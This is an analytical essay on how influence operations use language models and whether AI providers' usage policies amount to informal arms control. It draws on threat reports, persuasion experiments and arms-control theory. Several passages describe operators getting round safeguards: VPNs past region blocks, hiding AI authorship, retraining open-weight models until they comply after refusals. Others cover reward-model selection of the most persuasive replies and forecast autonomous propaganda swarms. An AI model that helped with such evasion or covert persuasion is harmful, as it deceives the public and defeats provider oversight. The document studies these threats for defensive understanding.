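# AI Providers' Usage Policies as Informal Arms Control over Influence Operations

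## What is a generative influence operation?

A generative influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to shape opinion or politics whose operators use AI models to write, translate, illustrate, plan or manage the work. The operators usually hide who is behind it. The AI is most often a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to written instructions, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The companies that run these models and sell access to them (providers) forbid such use in their usage policies, ban the accounts they catch and publish threat reports on the cases. Some of the banned users worked for governments, so the policies have come to resemble informal arms control, in which a private seller decides whether a state's propagandists may use a particular tool.

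### Definition and boundaries

Researchers studied influence operations long before language models could write convincing text, and they have never settled on one wording. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) defines them as efforts to influence public or political debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) refers to "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". AI providers use similar terms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses "influence operations" to mean deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or politics without revealing the identity or intentions of those responsible.

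All of these definitions require concealment or deception, but none requires the message to be false, as Goldstein and colleagues explicitly note. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026, for example, a fake think tank called the "International Burke Institute" stocked its website with genuine scholarship, some of it under the wrong authors' names. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Nimmo uses "disinformation" to mean the deliberate spreading of false information, so an influence operation may contain a great deal of it or none.

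Open state propaganda falls outside the definition, even when it lies, because the audience can see who is speaking. Party leaflets and company advertisements normally name their sponsors too. People in all these trades can still do work that meets the definition. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes staff and contractors of Russian state media among its cases because they passed claims through a chain of outlets so that each seemed to confirm the last. The company also found a Kenyan marketer astroturfing (faking grassroots support) for a government minister and retail brands, using one template to produce fifty posts at a time.

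An influence operation can count as generative even if people do much of the work, as in two Russian cases. The operators behind the Burke Institute used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting its site. The other operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these people wrote much of the operation's material themselves and apparently did not know whom they were working for.

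### The stages of an operation

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) draws on cases from Meta's investigators and divides online operations of all kinds into a chain of ten links. The first is acquiring assets, such as internet addresses, email accounts, phone numbers, social media profiles, and sometimes an office. Not every operator goes through every link, and breaking any one of them can disrupt at least part of an operation. Five kinds of work matter most for the use of language models.

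Operators first choose whom to reach and which dispute to exploit. At this stage, a model can turn census tables, voter records or an opponent's posts into profiles and talking points. Anthropic found a Turkish technology firm using Claude to do this for all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia.

Next, the operators need a fake person or institution to speak through. A language model supplies names, biographies and a consistent manner of speech, and image generators supply the faces. The language model also removes the mistakes that used to reveal foreign writers. Goldstein and colleagues mention misused idioms, a repeated grammatical error and a backtick typed in place of an apostrophe.

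The most obvious use of a model is to write the content. Without one, an operation needs people who know the target language, and operations that save on writers tend to paste the same text everywhere, which lets investigators find the whole network by searching for one phrase. A model can word the same message differently each time, translate it, or slant one news story in opposite directions for different readers. Some operators then try to hide that a model wrote the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

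Operators also amplify their posts by using other accounts they control to repost, like and reply, so that a message looks popular. A model can write fifty replies in fifty different voices, as well as the code that logs in to many accounts and schedules their posts. But operators still have to build, buy or steal what a model cannot supply: the accounts, the phone numbers that verify them and the followers who see the posts.

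Finally, operators report to a superior or a client, and many use a chatbot to write or edit the reports. One user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives' updates to their bosses revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Such documents show a provider parts of an operation that a social media company rarely sees. They need careful reading, because the writer wants to impress. Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies have historically inflated the impact of their influence operations for bureaucratic gain.

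### Who runs them

The people running an operation (its operators) are a mixed group. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers nine cases, and they include nearly every type:

- State bodies. Anthropic tied three accounts to Iranian propaganda institutions, and one, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates.
- State media. Contributors to the Russian outlets Sputnik and RT used Claude as an editorial desk.
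- Contractors, who sell influence to clients. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and changed political sides from one audience to the next.
- Party activists. A single person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news in favour of the Awami League, a party then out of power. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.
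- Exile movements. Staff of media outlets belonging to an Iranian opposition group abroad, the People's Mojahedin Organization, impersonated a real activist.

Goldstein and colleagues expected outsourced firms to become more important as models cut the cost of writing, and contractors appear often in recent cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces one cluster of accounts to what was probably a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Hiring a firm gives the client deniability and makes attribution, or judging who is behind an operation, much harder. Anthropic could name the French agency but could not establish who had paid it, and found no evidence that any government had directed the work. The provider's customer may thus be a small marketing business, with any state client out of sight.

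### Closed and open-weight models

A trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to produce text. Whoever holds the weights controls the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a partner. Everything users send, whether through a website or their own software, goes to those servers. This lets the provider train the model to refuse certain requests, scan what users ask for, keep records that investigators can search later, and close accounts. The provider can also refuse to serve whole countries, which is known as region blocking. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks Iran, but operators in all three countries have got in by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location.

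An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, as the Chinese developers of the well-known DeepSeek and Qwen families do. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and run it privately, so the developer receives no record of the requests and has no account to close. The developer's licence may still forbid propaganda, and the model may still decline some requests because of its training, but users can retrain it on their own examples until it complies. A hosting company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor them much as OpenAI monitors its own, but an operator who wants privacy can run the model without a host.

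In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was plainly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, but OpenAI could not confirm this. OpenAI learned of all this only because the user kept returning to ChatGPT, a closed model, for editing.

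Even with a closed model, a provider sees only part of an influence operation. Anthropic says it may catch an operation while its operators are still building it, earlier than a social media company would, but that it can't see what happens to the content after it is published. From then on, it depends on public reporting, independent researchers and data from other companies.

### Measuring reach: the Breakout Scale

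Both OpenAI and Anthropic rate the operations they find on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. The six-step scale tracks how far a message has spread from where operators planted it. Nimmo's examples predate generative AI, and several involve the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake American social media accounts.

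| Category | How far the content has spread | Illustration from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | In 2017 a Polish network sent 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, accusing protesters of being fake. The topic died within hours. |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on any | A pro-Chinese spam network posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and only its own accounts reacted. |
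| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a Washington pizzeria, spread from fringe forums to other social media before the press took it up. |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The *Los Angeles Times* embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in a 2017 story about Starbucks. |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | Donald Trump told a 2016 rally that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, a story that the Russian state outlet Sputnik had promoted. |
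| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian military intelligence stole and leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016, and the party's chairwoman resigned. |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, so it can later rise or fall. It also reflects potential impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston and encouraged one side to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and some 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still places the episode in Category 6, because an investigator who spotted it beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

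The scale does not measure changes of opinion, and Nimmo did not intend it to. That would take polls before, during and after a campaign. Investigators usually find an operation after it has started, do not know what its operators wanted, and cannot separate its effect from everything else that shapes opinion on a large subject. Nimmo argues that a message has to reach a community before it can change anything there, and outsiders can observe when it does reach one.

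Harm to a particular person is the more serious omission. According to OpenAI, the Chinese user's reports described fake obituaries and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, and thousands of false complaints meant to get another critic's account restricted. Neither tactic needs a large audience to hurt its target. In the similar Iranian exile case, the operators used Claude to imitate an activist on Telegram and hold live conversations with his contacts, and they compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included arrest histories. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, which fairly reflects its reach but is a poor guide to the danger for anyone it deceived. A low rating in a threat report is therefore best read as a measure of exposure only. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, proposes a wider framework that includes one-to-one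 conversations between people and AI and the gradual process of joining a community.

### Early history, 2019 to 2023

Worry about automated propaganda shaped the release of language models from early on. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text with some fluency, but published only a small version. It said people might use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate abusive posts. It released larger versions in stages and the complete weights that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through its own servers under tight restrictions, which it later loosened.

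In October 2021, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gathered 30 specialists to discuss the threat. Goldstein and colleagues published the resulting report in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, make campaigns easier to scale and make messages harder to detect. They also identified four points for intervention. Developers and governments could influence how models are built, for instance by controlling AI hardware. Providers could restrict access to models through stricter usage rules and new norms about releasing them. Social media platforms could make distribution harder, for example by requiring proof that an account belongs to a real person. Schools and other institutions could help audiences judge what they read.

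Usage policies belong to the access stage. Goldstein and colleagues did not expect them, or any reasonable set of measures, to fully prevent the use of language models in propaganda. They noted that developers had already made some models only slightly less capable than GPT-3 fully public, with no restrictions on use. One of the "critical unknowns" they listed was whether governments or industries would establish norms against using models for propaganda. They suggested that a coalition of states that agreed to abstain could penalize those that did not.

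## How much does AI add to a propaganda campaign?

A provider that bans an operator takes away only what its model was contributing. If the operator could have done as well with hired writers, even a strictly enforced ban does little to hinder the campaign. A language model might help an influence operation by making text cheaper and more fluent, making the message more persuasive, or putting it in front of more people. There is good evidence that models make text cheaper. Their effect on persuasion depends heavily on whether they write articles or hold conversations, and the cases that providers have published suggest that models have so far done little to help campaigns reach more people.

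### Cheaper text

Before language models, propagandists needed staff to publish in volume. At the height of its work on the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a 2025 paper. That took 400 people, who wrote blogs and comments, made memes and ran fake personas across 470 pages, accounts and groups. The French advertising agency that Anthropic banned had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, all using one Claude account. Its prompts specified a fixed format, an exact length and three or four internal links per article, so that the output could go straight onto its fake news sites. The Russian staff did much more than write, so the two counts are only loosely comparable.

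Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied one propaganda site before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly looked like an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional template, but belonged to a Russian operation that spread stories against Ukraine. Until 20 September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. From about that day it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because some published articles accidentally included the model's notes to its user. One article carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, and others mentioned a "cynical tone" about NATO or a slant in favour of Trump.

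The team collected 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before, excluding the two months just before the switch, when output had sagged. Its subject matter also widened. The researchers used a statistical method to estimate what share *p* of each article belonged to each of 28 themes, then computed the article's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when an article keeps to one theme and rises as it spreads over several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more themes, which is only indirect evidence about the range of the whole site, but the researchers also found that the site drew on a broader set of sources and wrote more about guns and crime.

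Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time, and nobody outside the operation knows what it cost to run. Copying and pasting had been nearly free, so the saving on writing was probably small. The operators gained text that investigators could no longer trace by searching for a phrase, and they could now slant any mainstream story. Most of the AI-written articles also served to make the site look real enough to pass off more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Because these filler articles were inexpensive to produce, the site was also easy to replace. Within months of the BBC exposing DC Weekly in December 2023, several similar sites appeared, posing as the newspapers of other American cities.

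The saving matters most to operators with few staff. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, credited generative AI with lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence. In Anthropic's cases, individual contributors to Russian state media used Claude to produce what would normally take a team of trained editors, and Iranian propaganda bodies used it to draft doctrine manuals and campaign plans that would otherwise have needed a staffed office. The Chinese user whom OpenAI linked to law enforcement claimed 300 operators in a single province, and an organisation of that size would lose less if a provider shut it out.

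### Persuasion on the page

A campaign would also gain if AI-written propaganda convinced more readers than human-written propaganda. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested this with GPT-3 in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, on subjects such as American drone strikes and sanctions on Syria. They reduced each to a one-sentence thesis, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. For each subject, GPT-3 wrote three new articles, using a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. Each of 8,221 American adults read propaganda on two of the subjects and rated the theses of all six. Their ratings on the four unread subjects served as the control.

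Without reading anything on the subject, 24.4% of people agreed with the propaganda's thesis. After reading the real propaganda, 47.4% did, and after reading GPT-3's version, 43.5%. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles had failed to make the intended point, and leaving them out raised the GPT-3 figure to 45.6%. When the researchers also cleaned up the prompts, as a fluent English speaker might, and counted only the best of the three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That last figure is favorable to GPT-3 because the researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles, while a propagandist would have to guess or run their own survey.

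Wack and colleagues ran a similar test on DC Weekly. They took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after, and showed them to 880 American adults. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' arguments. The older, copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible with either set.

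Both experiments measured opinion immediately after paid participants had read an article, so they overstate the effect of an article that someone scrolls past. They are more useful for comparing AI with human writers, and suggest that a model released in 2020 could already write propaganda about as convincing as that of working propagandists, with a fraction of the effort. Denying the newest models to an operator who only wants articles therefore does little to hinder them, because older or downloadable models are good enough.

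### Persuasion in conversation

Models have a clearer advantage when they can hold a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, and the difference was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

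The researchers then looked for what made some conversations more persuasive than others. Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal details about the user, the method that most worries critics of targeted propaganda, added less than one point. Instructing the model to argue from facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it shifted people's views, but accuracy suffered. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

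The result that most complicates efforts to restrict access concerns Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. After ordinary training for conversation, it moved opinion by about 6 points. The researchers then used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, Llama drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect to about 9 points, similar to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which by outside estimates used roughly fifty times as much computation in training.

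An operator would find this method harder to copy than it sounds. Its reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which is a closed model, and it needed many conversations in which people's opinions had been measured before and after. The small model had also only caught up with an earlier version of GPT-4o. By March 2025, further training by OpenAI had raised GPT-4o's effect to nearly 12 points, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

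*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that compared leading models with human persuaders. The first three experiments were about British policy questions. The figures below are shifts in agreement relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

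| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after about eight hours' coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI's lead came from volume. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better or worse than the coached debaters, and people rated it as more human. An operator running a fake persona faces much the same constraint, because a Telegram acquaintance who types 300 words in a second would be recognized as a bot. A persona slowed down to pass as a person would lose its advantage over experts, but it would still argue about as well as a coached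 debating champion, and one operator could run many such personas.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Everyone in these experiments had also agreed, for pay, to have a conversation chosen by the researchers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to ordinary life. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For the first group, the chatbot spent eight weeks slipping in arguments about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever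 the subject fitted, always arguing against the user's own view. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The third, a control group, received neither kind of persuasion.

Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers converted the answers into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation shifted 21%.

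The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw one. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would be less than 0.06 standard deviations, though many had seen only one or two mentions. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies. However, their experiment tested what a company could do to its own customers, whereas a propagandist's fake persona can choose the subject and start the conversation, as long as someone answers.

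### Reach

The "Fish Food" case in OpenAI's February 2026 report is an accidental test of how much the text matters. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, got seven tweets from ChatGPT with one prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, drew over 150,000 views. The least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, drew 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were a likelier explanation for the gap than the use of AI. Six posts are a tiny sample, and view counts do not show who saw them. But all six came from one prompt, so differences in the writing can hardly explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one.

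The Chinese user's reports include a larger tally, in which the user's unit counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or about 0.3%, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not check the count, which, if anything, probably overstates the unit's success. The posts against Sanae Takaichi that OpenAI found for itself did no better. Its investigators saw YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, had 108 views. According to the user, platforms had also removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which better writing would not have reversed.

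Operations reached more people when they used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine cases, including the French agency's thousands of articles, drew little or no authentic engagement. State broadcasters provided the widest genuine reach. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, for instance, used Claude to write scripts for a local FM station that would have had the same audience without Claude. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had founded the station in 2017.

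One way good text may help an operation win an audience is by getting its articles onto news sites. Two operations in OpenAI's report had negligible followings on Facebook, but OpenAI placed both at the low end of Category 4 on the Breakout Scale, the level for mainstream media, because established news sites had carried their articles. Argentine sites ran articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader. Several African sites ran articles under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. Apart from 53 articles, OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. Editors short of copy are presumably more likely to accept a fluent article than a clumsy one, but OpenAI could not establish how the Argentine sites came to accept theirs.

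### Whether automated personas change the picture

Many researchers read this evidence as showing that distribution is the main constraint on propaganda and text is a minor input. Propaganda was cheap and plentiful before language models, and most of it went unnoticed. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. If they are right, a provider that refuses to write posts does little to hinder an operator, and social media companies can do more because they control accounts and what people see.

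Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, that AI could loosen the bottleneck itself. The article is a forecast and reports no experiment. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied voices, adapt to the responses they get, work across platforms and need little human oversight. Such agents could map a social network, join communities and build followings there, then test many versions of a message and spread whichever works. Because people judge what is normal partly by what their peers seem to think, a crowd of apparently independent accounts could shift opinion even if no single account were especially persuasive. The accounts would also build their own audience by taking part in communities, whereas a conventional operation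 has to buy or borrow one.

The forecast relies on a contrast with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this illustrates the limits of human labour, which was too slow and expensive to keep adapting. The campaign also supports the sceptics, because the agency had 400 people running personas that could talk to anyone and still reached a narrow audience. Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions conditional and expect them to hold best where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is behind an account.

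Parts of a swarm already exist. The Turkish firm that used Claude to profile Malaysian constituencies also used it to build software for running about a thousand fake accounts on X. The software operated each account for a while to make it look genuine before using it, and let clients choose how many artificial views a politician should receive. Someone requested a million for the Malaysian prime minister. But Anthropic found no evidence that the network had reached real communities. The accounts mostly inflated one another's numbers, and the large view counts on the firm's dashboards came from its own tools.

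The dispute is about whether an automated persona can win real followers faster than platforms can find and remove it. The persuasion experiments cannot settle this, because the researchers provided the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also point out that platforms can demand proof of identity, and that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Decisions by social media companies will affect these obstacles as much as progress in AI will.

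They matter much less to an operator who wants to reach a few chosen people, as the Iranian exile group did by imitating an activist on Telegram. The activist's relationships supplied the audience and the trust, and the model supplied the conversation, the kind of persuasion it does best. Losing access to the model hurts such an operator more than losing a batch of tweets, because the operator then has to find people with the time and skill to keep up every conversation by hand.

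## In what sense can a company's rules be arms control?

Arms control, as strategists have used the term since about 1960, is restraint that rivals accept because it serves both of them, and it breaks down when one side decides that it no longer does. A usage policy is better described as supplier control, a limit that the sellers of a technology place on who may have it, which breaks down when the buyer finds another seller. The policy resembles arms control on the surface, since it forbids something, the provider watches for breaches, and users who break the rule can lose their accounts. But the governments behind some of those accounts never accepted the rule, and the provider promises them nothing for obeying it.

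### What arms control means

The most widely used definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. In a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they wrote that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to make the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and to limit the violence if war comes. According to Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common. This common interest does not depend on goodwill. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggested that rivals might find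 it easier to reach an understanding if they openly admitted their distrust.

Writers of the period disagreed about how formal arms control had to be. Robert Bowie's definition required an "agreement among several powers", while Schelling thought that much arms control would be tacit. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything. Schelling counted the pause as "a genuine instance" of arms control because each side probably expected the other to resume if it did. He also mentioned that patrolling bombers stayed behind certain lines, which the other side could presumably recognise. As far as he knew, neither government had ever stated these traffic rules, and each conveyed them by following them.

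Schelling argued that a tacit limit must be simple and obvious, and mark a difference of kind rather than degree, because the parties have no text to consult. Two enemies in a limited war might tacitly agree to use no nuclear weapons, but they would be much less likely to agree that way on a maximum size for them.

A company's rule could count as arms control without being a treaty, but reciprocity is a harder requirement to meet. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* takes the strict view that "unilateral arms control is an oxymoron", although a state may move first in the hope that its rival will follow.

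Several related ideas do not require reciprocity. Disarmament aims to eliminate weapons, whereas arms control can leave them in place or even allow more of them if that makes war less likely. Non-proliferation tries to keep a weapon from spreading to more countries. Daase and Kuhn, in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, point out that it is always asymmetric, because some states may have the weapon and others may not. Export controls let a government restrict what its own companies sell abroad, without the foreign buyer's consent. Masnick, writing on the website Techdirt in June 2026, described the Trump administration imposing export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after which the company shut off access. Unlike such an order, a usage policy is the company's own choice. Sanctions cut a country or person off from trade or finance to punish them or change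 their behaviour, also without their consent.

Daase and Kuhn note that "arms control" has no universal definition, that people often use it as an umbrella term for several of these ideas, and that some forms may even be non-cooperative. On the loosest reading, almost any rule that keeps a harmful tool from a rival would qualify, but the term would then no longer distinguish a limit that a state has accepted from one that somebody else has imposed on it.

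### Who has made the comparison

Writers have compared AI companies' rules with arms control mainly in debates about weapons. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, arguing that leading AI companies are building "internal arms control infrastructure" that no outside institution requires or oversees. Sofi's main example is Anthropic's advertisement for a specialist to help prevent Claude from assisting with chemical weapons and explosives. He likens such employees to the verification officers of an international body, except that they answer to a board and a chief executive, who can overrule or dismiss them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and deep expertise, but it cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its tests for review.

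Sofi expects these private arrangements to break down under competition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate, and explained that one company's restraint does not work if its competitors show none. This worry applies less to propaganda, because a company that pauses development could lose its place in the market, while one that closes a few dozen propagandists' accounts loses almost no revenue.

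The comparison with chemical weapons is also limited because nearly every state has accepted a ban on them by treaty. A company that stops its model from explaining how to make nerve agents is helping to enforce that ban, whereas one that bans covert propaganda relies mostly on its own authority because no treaty of comparable strength supports it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* uses "AI arms control" differently, for Anthropic's idea that leading laboratories in several countries might slow down together. Each would stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped too. The article expresses doubt that the history of arms control offers an adequate model for this. The proposal still has the structure that Schelling described, because rivals would be limiting themselves, whereas a company's usage policy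 limits its customers.

No one appears to have worked through the comparison for influence operations, so the analysis below is original except for its categories, which come from the arms control literature.

### The comparison, part by part

| Part | Arms control between states | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Rival states | A company and its customers |
| Prohibited conduct | Testing, building, deploying or using a kind of weapon | Using the company's model for covert propaganda, among other things |
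| Verification | Inspections, satellites, exchanged data | The provider's records of what users ask for |
| Enforcement | The other side stops complying | Refused requests, closed accounts, published reports |
| Reciprocity | Each side holds back because the other does | None between states |
| Exit | Withdrawal, often after formal notice | The company rewrites the policy, or the user goes elsewhere |

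The resemblance is closest in verification, where a provider has some advantages over a government. Schelling admitted that the United States had no right to inspect Soviet sites during the pause in testing and could not be sure that the Soviet Union was keeping to it. The provider of a closed model can read the requests its users send. But a provider sees only its own product, while arms inspectors try to account for all of a country's weapons of a given kind. OpenAI therefore could not directly observe the campaign against Sanae Takaichi once it apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

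A provider's ban on influence operations is much less clear than a ban on nuclear tests. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions for successful arms control, and considers broad bans on AI unlikely to succeed because it has so many uses. Even a ban limited to propaganda is hard to apply, because the same text can be used openly or deceptively. A health ministry might request fifty cheerful posts about a new hospital to publish under its own name, while a firm might request the same posts to spread across fifty fake accounts. The deception usually happens after the text has left the provider's servers, so the provider has to infer it from other clues, such as instructions to invent a persona or to vary the wording between accounts.

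Enforcement also works differently. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* explains that no outside authority can force states to comply with arms control agreements, so they generally rely on reciprocity. A state that breaks an agreement risks losing the other side's restraint. A provider cannot retaliate in kind, but it can withdraw the tool, which few parties to a treaty can do. The effect depends on the operator, and losing one account was probably a minor setback for the Bangladeshi activist who had 29 Claude accounts. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that websites, cloud services and social media platforms have long restricted what their users may do, and that enforcement is uneven.

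Publishing a threat report is a further penalty, since it can expose an operation that its operators wanted to keep secret. It loosely resembles confidence-building measures, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes as attempts to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. However, states that take part in such measures share information about themselves, while a threat report discloses someone else's conduct.

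### Consent and return

A usage policy involves a kind of consent. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to comply with its usage policy, and OpenAI's *Education Terms* likewise make its policies part of the contract. Whoever accepts those terms gets the use of a model in return. But that person may be a junior employee or a contractor, and accepting a website's terms does not bind the ministry that commissioned the work. Operators who get around a region block have agreed to a contract that the company never meant to offer them.

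The policy also gives a state no reason to hold back. If every Russian contractor stopped using ChatGPT for propaganda, OpenAI would owe Russia nothing, and no other government would call off its own operations in response. Schelling's tacit bargains required that each side could recognize the other's conduct as an offer and respond to it. A company's terms of service contain no such offer to a government. The coalition of abstaining states that Goldstein and colleagues suggested would be much closer to arms control in the ordinary sense.

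States might have some common interest in such a deal, since a government that runs influence operations is usually also a target of them. That interest is weaker than the one nuclear powers have in avoiding the danger Schelling feared, that two of them might stumble into a war neither wanted because each was afraid of being attacked first. Covert propaganda creates no comparable pressure to strike first, and it is now so cheap that giving it up would save very little money.

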